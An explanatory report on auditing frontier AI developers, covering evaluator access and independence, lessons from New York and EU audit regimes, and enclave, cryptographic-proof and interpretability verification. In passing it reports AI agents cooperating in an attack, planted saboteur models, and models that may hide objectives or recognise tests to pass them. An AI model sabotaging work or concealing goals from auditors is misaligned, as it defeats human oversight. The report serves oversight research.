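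Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed made a harsher criticism. All three had been closely involved with METR's report on Hugging Face. They argue that the new terms are a retreat from Altman's pledge and make it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wants. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls that in his last week at OpenAI he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate after Altman's pledge, and says nobody had a good answer.

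According to thezvi, the reason given for the dismissals was inappropriate sharing of information during an outside collaboration on safety. He leaves open whether the dismissals were justified. OpenAI may have had good grounds, since working with outsiders does not entitle employees to tell them everything. The three also have a personal grievance against the company, although Transluce's description of its access supports their main complaint. Whether or not the company acted fairly, employees who don't know which disclosures led to the dismissals may tell the new assessors less.

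### Money and other ties

Anthropic requires its evaluators to hold no stake in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally, Clubic reports. Yet it is paying Accenture directly for the first phase of Accenture's work, and each company plans to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years. Accenture also promotes Anthropic's tools to its clients. Anthropic thinks the government or a dedicated fund should eventually pay for such evaluations. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report, so independence and transparency are critical. That trust is harder to earn when an evaluator's parent company is a business partner of the developer.

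METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but its *Featured Research* lists Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that have given it free use of their models. It has other funding, including commitments of about $71 million raised in the six months to August 2026. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, doubt that METR is independent of Anthropic, because both have roots in the AI safety movement. Evaluators who fear an AI catastrophe might be too quick to see danger in a model, or too ready to trust a company that shares their fears.

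METR's own disclosures are better evidence of company influence than its social ties are. In both of its 2026 investigations, METR's desire to keep companies cooperating affected what it wrote, even though no company was paying it. A public fund could replace Accenture's fees, but it would not remove this pressure. An evaluator with a legal right of access would have less reason to protect the relationship, because its access would not depend on the developer inviting it back.

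The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the offer down. Refusing such an offer shows some independence, but thezvi thinks Goodfire's work for OpenAI looks much like contract work.

### How far the cases generalise

Outsiders can evidently do useful work inside a frontier developer. Six METR employees now have access at Anthropic comparable to that of its risk staff, despite the company's concerns about secrecy. The investigators at OpenAI reconstructed how hundreds of agents had cooperated in an attack and noticed that the first records they received were incomplete, neither of which an evaluator with three days of queries could have done.

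It is much harder to learn from these cases how common such problems are, because the companies volunteered, chose the evaluators and usually chose the subject. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's Attorney General alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Some of the 80 may be trivial. But METR and Redwood's report covers only one of them, which attracted worldwide attention, so it is a poor guide to the others.

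Readers also cannot tell how much they are missing. An evaluator's statement that redactions did not affect its conclusions is reassuring only about the material it saw, not about records the company never showed it. Transluce's list of refused requests will help readers judge the limits of its work, but Transluce can request only records it knows or suspects exist.

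## What audit laws already in force have produced

New York City has required outside audits of some hiring software since July 2023, and the largest online platforms published their first required audits under the EU's Digital Services Act at the end of 2024. Under both laws, companies hire their own auditors. In New York, few employers posted an audit, and auditors struggled to get the data for a simple calculation. In Europe, auditors had a legal right to the data but often declined to assess the hardest questions.

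### A simple calculation in New York

New York's Local Law 144 covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. Every year the employer must have an independent auditor check whether the software's results differ by sex or race. The employer must also post a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the software.

The main result of an audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants. The women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could post a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool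 without breaking that law, though other discrimination laws apply.

A selection rate is a bounded claim. The auditor needs a table of applicants and outcomes, and doesn't need to see inside the model.

Even so, few audits appeared. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched for audits by 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to 30 minutes per employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit. The sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about other parts of the job market.

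The employers without a posted audit may not have broken the law, because each employer decides whether its software is covered. Two companies could use the same model and reach different conclusions, depending on how much weight they give its scores. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law, uses an exempt tool or uses no such tool.

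The posted results looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below that level. Several had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post the results. Employers have a reason not to post, since a bad ratio could help someone sue for discrimination, while the fine for not posting is at most $1,500 a day per violation. Wright and colleagues could not prove that employers were withholding unfavourable audits, but their findings are consistent with it.

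Gerchick and colleagues later collected 44 reports covering 116 audits, published up to November 2024. They found that missing demographic data could often hide a ratio below 0.8. Suppose 200 of 400 men and 180 of 400 women advance, a ratio of 0.9, and another 200 applicants do not state their sex. If 100 of those applicants were men who advanced at the same 50% rate and 100 were women, none of whom advanced, the true ratio would be 0.72.

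### How auditors got their data

*Auditing Work* (Groves et al., 2024) draws on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners involved with the New York law. The law binds employers, but the vendors that build and sell the tools often control the data. Some vendors did not want to release it, and non-disclosure agreements made access harder. One auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive with the vendor" to obtain what the audit needed.

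Some employers gave auditors little data at first and allowed full access only after early results pointed to a problem. One employer had no record of applicants' gender and assumed an even split because the national population is split about evenly. The rules forbid such guesses, but auditors said the practice continued.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the city's rules let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm and what evidence to collect. That freedom is useful to an honest auditor, but it also makes cheating easy. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that, in bad faith, "we could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The independence rule was also loose enough that another department of the employer's own company did some of the early audits, on the theory that this was sufficiently independent.

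Not all of these problems would recur with frontier AI. A frontier developer builds its own model, so an auditor with a right to the developer's materials, as auditors in Illinois will have, mostly avoids relying on a third party with no obligation to cooperate. Thresholds based on computing power and revenue also make it harder for a company to declare itself exempt. But selecting records is a worse problem with frontier AI. An auditor of a hiring tool can ask for every applicant's record from a given year and recompute the ratio, while an auditor looking for signs of sabotage in millions of transcripts has to work from a sample and has no formula for detecting whether someone left out the important ones.

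### What the city's enforcers missed

The New York State Comptroller reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints, but many would never have reached it. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, operators misrouted 75 per cent of them.

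The department had also reviewed 32 posted audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate.

To find what it missed, the department needed staff who knew what to look for and followed a procedure. Better access would not have helped, because both teams were reading published documents. State officials who receive audits of frontier developers will also need such staff, and their job will be harder because they will have few numbers as simple as an impact ratio to check.

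### What auditors of online platforms are owed

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to undergo an independent audit every year. The company must cooperate and give the auditor "access to all relevant data", including data about its algorithms (Holznagel, 2025, *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*). The European Commission's detailed rules require auditors to analyse compliance themselves, including for algorithms, and to run tests if they still have reasonable doubts. If the audit opinion is not positive, the auditor must recommend how the company could comply.

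Of the first 19 reports, Compact's *From regulation to reality* counts 18 as negative, all but Wikipedia's. A report can be negative overall even if the platform met most of its obligations. KPMG (2026), which audits some of the platforms, compared the individual conclusions across the first two rounds of audits.

| Conclusion | First round | Second round (published late 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
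| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

KPMG describes this as steady improvement, and some of it may be. But each column adds up to 100 per cent, so the figures apparently leave out cases in which an auditor declined to conclude. If auditors had reached 100 conclusions in the first round, 11 of them negative, and then declined to conclude in five of those 11 cases in the next round, the negative share would have fallen to about 6 per cent without any platform changing its behaviour.

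### Why auditors declined to conclude

The obligations most like those for frontier AI are in Articles 34 and 35 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which require platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as risks to fundamental rights and public health. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that in the first round of audits, auditors declined to give an opinion on these articles for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Only the social network X received any negative opinions on them.

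The auditors said they could not be confident in a conclusion because the Commission was already investigating and might hold contrary evidence they had not seen. EY, one of the Big Four accounting firms, declined to conclude on 14 provisions for Facebook for this reason, though it also reported that the company had cooperated fully and set no limits on its work. An industry group that includes EY, KPMG and Deloitte had recommended this approach. Albert suspects that the firms feared legal trouble if the Commission later contradicted them.

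Holznagel finds nothing in Article 37 that lets auditors skip an obligation because it is under investigation. The auditors' argument would also justify never reaching a conclusion, since someone else might always hold evidence that an auditor hasn't seen. Auditors usually handle this by stating what they examined and concluding on that basis. If they refuse to conclude, there is no independent opinion in the cases where the regulator already suspects a problem.

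Auditors were also reluctant to judge algorithms. EY inspected the code and documentation of YouTube's recommendation system and confirmed that its main parameters matched the public description. Even with this access to code, which most outside evaluators of frontier models would welcome, EY declined to give "any form of assurance" on the design, operation or monitoring of the algorithms, partly because algorithms may not consistently work as intended. KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in their reports on TikTok and LinkedIn.

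The auditors rarely interpreted the law either. EY's contract with Meta, which owns Facebook, excluded opinions on legal interpretation, so where the Act is vague EY quoted the company's own definition. The Act has rules about users who "frequently" post illegal content, for example, and Facebook's threshold starts at seven infringements in a year. Holznagel found no case in which EY told Meta that its definition was inadequate. (The audits did at least make these definitions public.)

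It is harder to tell how much testing the auditors did. KPMG classifies most of the first-round work as substantive testing, either alone or combined with checks on internal controls, but Holznagel found the descriptions too abstract to show what the auditors had tested. His example is Article 38, which requires large platforms to offer recommendations that aren't based on profiling. Campaigners had complained that Facebook and Instagram did not keep this setting after users chose it. EY did not mention the problem, though checking for it required only a phone and an account.

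The auditors have a partial defence, because nobody had audited duties like those in Articles 34 and 35 before and there were no settled benchmarks for whether a platform had done enough about a risk to public health. Most auditors checked that the company had a documented process. Frontier AI auditors will be under the same pressure to check process, probably more so in Illinois, where the law makes the developer's framework a large part of the standard. The European experience is less informative about auditing a model's hidden properties. Users and researchers can observe many of a platform's harms and contradict a favourable audit, but they may have no way to notice a model's hidden objective.

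### A critical auditor and its replacement

X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, did reach conclusions on obligations under investigation. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation system, advertising and use of data contributed to systemic risks. X claimed to have assessed the risks from data separately but could not produce that assessment for FTI. X also had a policy of leaving borderline posts up but limiting their reach. FTI criticised X for treating this policy only as a safeguard, when it might also create risks.

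FTI reached conclusions under the same law as the other auditors, so they could have done so too. Worse compliance at X may partly explain FTI's harsher findings, but it would not explain why the other firms declined to reach any conclusion.

X did not carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk. It cited the Commission's investigation, uncertainty about what the law required and the chance that the Commission would disagree with FTI. For the second round, X replaced FTI with BDO, a member of the industry group that had advised auditors not to reach conclusions on obligations under investigation. BDO reached no conclusion on those obligations. Of the 19 platforms that have published two rounds of reports, only X and AliExpress changed auditors.

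BDO's silence was predictable from the group's published guidance, so a company that wanted to avoid a second negative opinion could have chosen its auditor on that basis. X's motives are unknown, and a change of auditor can be healthy. Some other EU audit rules require one from time to time. Frontier developers that choose their own auditors could also use published guidance to pick one unlikely to give a negative opinion.

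### What financial auditing adds

Accountants have dealt with this conflict of interest for much longer. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compares nine audit regimes, including those for company accounts, aircraft and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. It cites accounting research for the view that private auditors do poor work when they have conflicts of interest with the companies they audit. Wright and colleagues cite air pollution studies in which researchers found fabricated data from both third-party auditors and the regulated companies.

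In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 forbids auditors to sell certain other services to the companies whose accounts they audit. Two auditors interviewed by Groves and colleagues contrasted this with New York, where some firms sold advice alongside the bias audit. Lawmakers could impose a similar ban on frontier AI auditors without first solving any technical problem.

The United States also has a public body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, that oversees auditors. Brundage and colleagues want an equivalent for AI that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Stein and colleagues describe how audit regimes differ but do not assess how well each one works, so their comparison does not measure how much such oversight improves audits. The Comptroller's review in New York shows that a second review can find many problems that the first missed, but it does not show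 whether auditors would have been more careful if they had expected one.

Auditors of frontier AI developers have the same incentive to please a paying client as accounting firms do. It may be stronger for AI auditors because they have only a handful of possible clients, while an accounting firm that loses one client has many others. Public inspection would apply only partly to AI audits. An inspector could check whether the auditor chose its own sample, kept records and reported unfavourable results, but would have no settled standard for judging a test for hidden objectives.

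Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in the most safety-critical evaluations, especially those with grey-box or white-box access, and leave much of the rest to private auditors under public oversight. Officials would not depend on the developer for their next contract, but a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of staff, by the paper's rough estimate.

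## Prototypes and proposals for deeper checks

Public oversight could make auditors more independent, but auditors would still have to examine models that developers do not want to hand over. Researchers have built two kinds of tool for this, sealed hardware and cryptographic proofs, and run them on real models, though not the most advanced ones. Checking a model's internals with these tools and auditing a whole company to a stated level of confidence are still mostly proposals.

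### An audit inside sealed hardware

A developer wants to keep its weights secret, and an auditor wants to keep the test questions secret so that nobody can train a model to pass the test. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) calls this the "dual confidentiality dilemma". One solution is a trusted execution environment, or enclave, hardware that runs a computation in isolation and can prove which code it ran. The enclave encrypts its memory, so even the owner of the computer can't read it.

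Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that works as follows.

1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the audit's code and test questions.
2. The enclave starts up from a known software image and creates a new encryption key. Its chip signs an attestation, a statement of which software is running and which key it created.
3. The developer and the auditor check the signature and compare the software with the trusted version. The developer then encrypts the model so that only the enclave can open it, and the auditor does the same with the code and questions.
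4. The enclave runs the test and releases a single overall result, such as an accuracy score.
5. The chip signs another attestation, which ties the score to hashes of the model, the code and the questions. (A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters the file.) The enclave publishes this attestation in a public log.

Users can later check that they are talking to the audited model. The developer loads the model into a new enclave, which shuts down if the model's hash doesn't match the log. This would also help evaluators who test an early version before release. They could use the hash to check whether the released model differed from the version they tested, though not by how much.

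The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, on Amazon's enclaves. These enclaves had no GPU (the kind of chip that normally runs AI models), so Schnabl and colleagues used ordinary processors and compressed the model's weights to 4 bits each. The model answered 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic requests.

| | Enclave | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | GPU, no enclave, uncompressed model |
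|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on knowledge questions | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

A token is a word or part of a word. By these figures, running in the enclave cost about 48 times as much as running on the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times matches the run on the processor without an enclave. Most of the extra cost therefore came from not using a GPU, and the enclave itself only roughly doubled the processor's cost. The sums are small, but 100,000 tokens would have taken about 15 hours.

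Compression creates another difficulty, because the compressed model is not the one people use. The enclave can compress the large model itself and attest that the small model came from it, but a safety failure could still appear in one model and not the other.

Both parties also have to trust the hardware's maker, here Amazon, and researchers have found several ways to attack enclaves. Repeating the audit on different makers' hardware would make results harder to fake, but a flaw in any of the enclaves could then leak the model or the questions.

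An attestation shows that a test ran as agreed, but the test itself may be poor. This enclave would also discard the evidence in transcripts by design, because it releases only a single score. When Anthropic's automated agent condensed its transcripts into averages and a summary, it lost the evidence against two of three saboteurs.

### Larger models and cryptographic proofs

Newer hardware has removed some of these limits. In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) described enclaves as suitable mainly for checks that fit on one GPU. In August, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) described a system that also encrypts the links between GPUs, so a model too big for one chip can stay protected across several. The slowdown can also be small. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts it at under 7 per cent for an 8-billion-parameter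 Llama model on a GPU and close to zero for a 70-billion-parameter one.

No one has yet published a trial on a frontier model. The software group OpenMined has tested evaluations that protect both sides' secrets with Anthropic and AISI, using enclaves on Nvidia's H100 GPUs. According to Brundage and colleagues, as of January 2026 these tests had covered only small systems not in commercial use.

Training a large model inside an enclave is still impractical. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes that the developer fine-tune a model as usual but record hashes of its intermediate states. A client can later pick parts of the process for an enclave to recompute, and check whether the results match the hashes. This would let the client check how the developer made the model, which may be the better defence against a developer who plants a backdoor.

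Cryptographic proofs do not require trust in a chip maker. The developer publishes a commitment that ties the developer to one set of weights. It then attaches a proof to an answer, showing that those weights produced the answer from a given prompt. Anyone can check the proof without having the weights.

Until recently such proofs were slow. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an earlier system, zkLLM, which took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters. The paper offers a much faster spot check of a path through the network. The check reveals the activations and associated weights along that path, and can presumably miss cheating that a full proof would expose.

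*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved that a 4,096-token run of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, was computed correctly. The proof took 92.5 seconds on one GPU, which is 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, but cost 6.4 cents. Each proof reveals a little about the model's weights, and about 20,000 proofs would be enough to leak a closed model's weights, so Sable suits open models.

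Anthropic has built a system, FlashProve, that hides the weights. According to Solberg, it has proved runs of Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters but uses only about 16 billion for each token. By default, its proof covers one token of output. An optional setting checks a whole reply by a looser standard, but a reply that someone had cut short would still pass.

Both systems produce proofs about a slightly different model from the original. Ordinary AI arithmetic gives results that vary with the hardware, so the systems replace it with exact whole-number arithmetic. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B chooses the same next token as the original 86.3 per cent of the time. For the proofs to be evidence about the model the public uses, a developer would have to offer the public the whole-number version, or an auditor would have to show that the two versions behave alike.

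Proofs of training are less developed. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) tested models of up to 13 billion parameters, and a 512-token challenge took 130.6 seconds for the largest. By comparison, developers train large models on trillions of tokens.

| Demonstration | Largest model | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Schnabl and colleagues | 8 billion parameters, compressed | A given model got a given score on a secret test |
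| zkLLM | 13 billion | Committed weights produced an output |
| *zkLLMPoT* | 13 billion | Part of the computation in training was correct |
| Solberg | 32 billion | Committed weights produced a whole reply |
| FlashProve | 400.7 billion, about 16 billion active | Committed weights, still hidden, produced a token |

These tools would stop a developer from showing auditors one model and selling another, but they wouldn't make the test better at detecting concealment by the model itself. If a model gave innocent answers because it had recognised the test, a proof would confirm only that the model gave those answers.

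### A pilot for evidence from a model's internals

An enclave could also let an outsider study activations without taking the weights away. Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary pilot of this. Their example is a developer that claims its model refuses to give detailed help with making biological weapons.

The claim has to say that the model reliably does something in a stated context, and the verifier must be able to settle it with test prompts that the verifier controls. As well as ordinary refusal rates, the developer supplies three kinds of evidence:

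- A linear probe that predicts from the model's activations whether a prompt asks for such help. Its AUROC must be at least 0.95 on examples held back from its training.
- An activation-patching experiment that identifies the components the refusals depend on. Disabling them must have an effect of at least 1.5 standard deviations on the refusal rate.
- A comparison with the model before its safety training, to show that the probe's signal or those components emerged during that training. Any increase is enough.

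The verifier or another independent body sets these minimums, and the developer can't negotiate them down. The verifier then reruns the developer's published code in an enclave. The two sides agree on the amount of computing in advance, for instance one day on an H100, partly so that the verifier can't keep searching until it finds something. The verifier must publish a report even if it reproduces only some or none of the evidence.

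The thresholds are less demanding than they look. The probe for falsified agent records discussed earlier would meet them, although it missed most of those records when its false-alarm rate was kept low. Seth and Sankarapu took their figure of 0.95 from research on probes for deception, so it may not suit a probe for weapons requests.

The patching threshold depends on how much refusal rates vary. If their standard deviation between batches of prompts is two percentage points, a fall from 98 to 95 per cent would meet the threshold, but such a small fall would be weak evidence that the model refuses because of those components.

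Seth and Sankarapu think that probes and smaller patching experiments are feasible now in enclaves on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They call both full patching on models above 405 billion parameters and any comparison that needs the weights from before safety training "aspirational". A developer with a closed frontier model might therefore supply only the probe and limited patching at first, which would leave the pilot without one of its three kinds of evidence.

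### What success in the pilot would show

An auditor can test whether a model refuses requests without looking inside it, for example by sending it several thousand varied requests for help with biological weapons and counting the refusals. Evidence from the internals might still help predict how the model would respond to untested requests. Refusals that depend on detecting that someone wants a weapon should extend to new wordings better than refusals that depend on the names of dangerous pathogens.

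But the pilot doesn't require the developer to tell these apart. Suppose a model learned in safety training to refuse whenever a prompt named one of 50 pathogens. A probe could detect the names, disabling the components that respond to them would reduce refusals, and those components would have emerged in safety training. The model could pass all three checks and still help someone who described a pathogen without naming it. The verifier would notice this only if the test prompts included such descriptions, and then counting refusals would be enough to reveal the problem.

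A successful pilot would provide almost no evidence for claims that something is absent from a model. A model with a hidden objective could refuse to help with biological weapons for the same reasons as a harmless model, using the same components. The claim "this model has no hidden objective" also doesn't fit the form the pilot requires, because nobody has test prompts that would settle it.

The refusal example is more useful as a rehearsal. It would show whether an outsider can rerun white-box experiments without seeing the weights, using a claim that ordinary tests can also check. It couldn't show whether evidence from a model's internals distinguishes a harmless model from a sophisticated deceptive one, although Seth and Sankarapu say that failure to do so would change their minds. To test that, the pilot would have to include models with planted objectives alongside harmless decoys.

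Seth and Sankarapu say the strongest objection to their proposal is that evidence from internals may be as fragile as behavioural evidence. A probe can give consistent readings while responding to something that only correlates with the property of interest. A developer could also train the model for the audit, so that it gives the probe a clear signal and the patching experiment a neat set of components, while other parts of the model determine its behaviour in use.

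They reply that the three kinds of evidence have different weaknesses, so agreement between them is worth more than any one result and is harder to fake. This is a reasonable defence against honest mistakes, though the pathogen example shows that one misunderstanding can affect all three. It is weaker against a developer who trains the model, writes the code for every experiment and knows the minimums beforehand. Rerunning that code shows only that someone else gets the same numbers. Seth and Sankarapu accept that any future standard must be designed to resist gaming, and they want the pilot to include attempts to cheat.

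### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how much to trust an audit's conclusion. The levels apply to the audit, so an audit at the highest level could still find that a company's safeguards are poor.

| Level | Time and access | Example of a conclusion | What the audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; black-box access and some documents | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that take skill to elicit; any deliberate concealment |
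| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, internal records, interviews | The auditor reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Years; white-box access and authority to examine anything | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Compromised monitoring or hardware |
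| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks and unannounced inspections | The company kept to agreed limits on fine-tuning for dangerous capabilities, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

An AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while the top two levels might cost several million dollars a year. Brundage and colleagues stress that these are loose estimates. They recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 soon for the leading companies. METR's team inside Anthropic already has some of what AAL-2 requires, including internal records and contact with staff.

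The top two levels are not yet feasible because they depend on tools and institutions that don't exist at the necessary scale. At AAL-3, auditors need records of computing use that are complete enough to expose a secret training run, with cryptographic evidence that the records are genuine. They also need continuous monitoring, thorough research on the models' internals, and payment from someone other than the company. AAL-4 adds several independent audit teams, hardware that produces evidence of the work it did, and destructive inspection of sample chips for tampering. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon, but they were uncertain about both dates. The published proofs of training are still far from covering a frontier training run.

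The levels mainly measure how well an audit would withstand deception by the company. Even the highest level offers much less assurance against deception by the model. An auditor at AAL-4 might establish that a company had hidden nothing, while both were wrong about the model's objectives. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit at AAL-3, where the remaining uncertainties include unknown weaknesses in the best alignment techniques.

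### What experts think deeper access puts at risk

Developers would worry more about theft and misuse as auditors moved up these levels. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) tried to work out which kinds of access justify which worries. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, published the study with support from Google. It draws on three online workshops and other consultations with 39 experts from AI companies, evaluators, government and civil society.

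The result is a matrix that rates types of access against types of security risk. A "high" rating means that an attack would be much harder without that access. These are some of the ratings:

| What the evaluator can do | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Getting around its safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query it | Medium | Not applicable | High |
| Read its internals | High | Not applicable | Medium |
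| Change its internals | Medium | High | High |

The experts considered the ability to change a model's internals the riskiest of all. That category includes the activation patching in Seth and Sankarapu's pilot, because patching changes a model's activations. But the change lasts for only one run, and nobody could take an altered model out of an enclave, so the rating probably overstates the danger of patching inside one.

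The row for reading internals has a similar problem, since it covers both weights and activations. Seeing selected activations through a controlled interface doesn't amount to stealing the model the way copying the weights does. A developer therefore shouldn't cite the row's "high" rating for theft as a reason to refuse access to activations alone.

Hurel and colleagues call the ratings "merely indicative". The ratings are based on expert judgement rather than a record of security failures during audits, because companies disclose few such incidents. Most of the examples come from other settings. One that fits is Meta's distribution of its LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023, after which the full weights appeared on a public file-sharing network.

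The matrix can help a developer choose precautions, such as access that expires automatically or enclaves that protect against theft. It doesn't include ratings of how much an auditor could learn from each kind of access, so a developer can't use it alone to decide whether the access is worth the risk.

### Asking developers to claim less

Governments could also ask developers to claim less, so that the claims better match the evidence. Seth and Sankarapu want laws to state what behavioural tests and documents can establish, and to set different standards of evidence for bounded claims and absence claims. If their pilot can't produce reproducible evidence, they think governments should narrow the claims that developers must support.

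This would change little in California or Illinois, whose laws don't demand absence claims. It would matter more for the EU's Code of Practice, which requires companies to justify the remaining risk, and for the promises companies make in their own safety frameworks.

For example, a company might now claim that its model will not sabotage safety research. A narrower claim would be that a named team, able to fine-tune the model, spent three weeks trying to elicit sabotage and saw none. The company could add that the team's methods had caught 9 of 12 planted saboteurs and wrongly flagged 1 of 12 harmless models. An auditor could check all of this. Readers who had put the chance that the model was a saboteur at 10 per cent could lower their estimate to about 3 per cent, if a real saboteur would be as easy to catch as the planted ones.

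The drawback is that the law would no longer require anyone to show that the risk of losing control of the model is acceptable, though this is the risk that worries people most. Developers could comply by supporting each narrow claim, so they would have less reason to pay for research into better tests. People might also take a long list of verified claims to mean that the model is safe, even if each claim was carefully worded.

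Regulators could reduce this drawback by making developers list the important claims they can't support, and by restricting how developers use a model while the list includes claims about loss of control. Regulators would then have to decide how strict to be without knowing how large the risk is.
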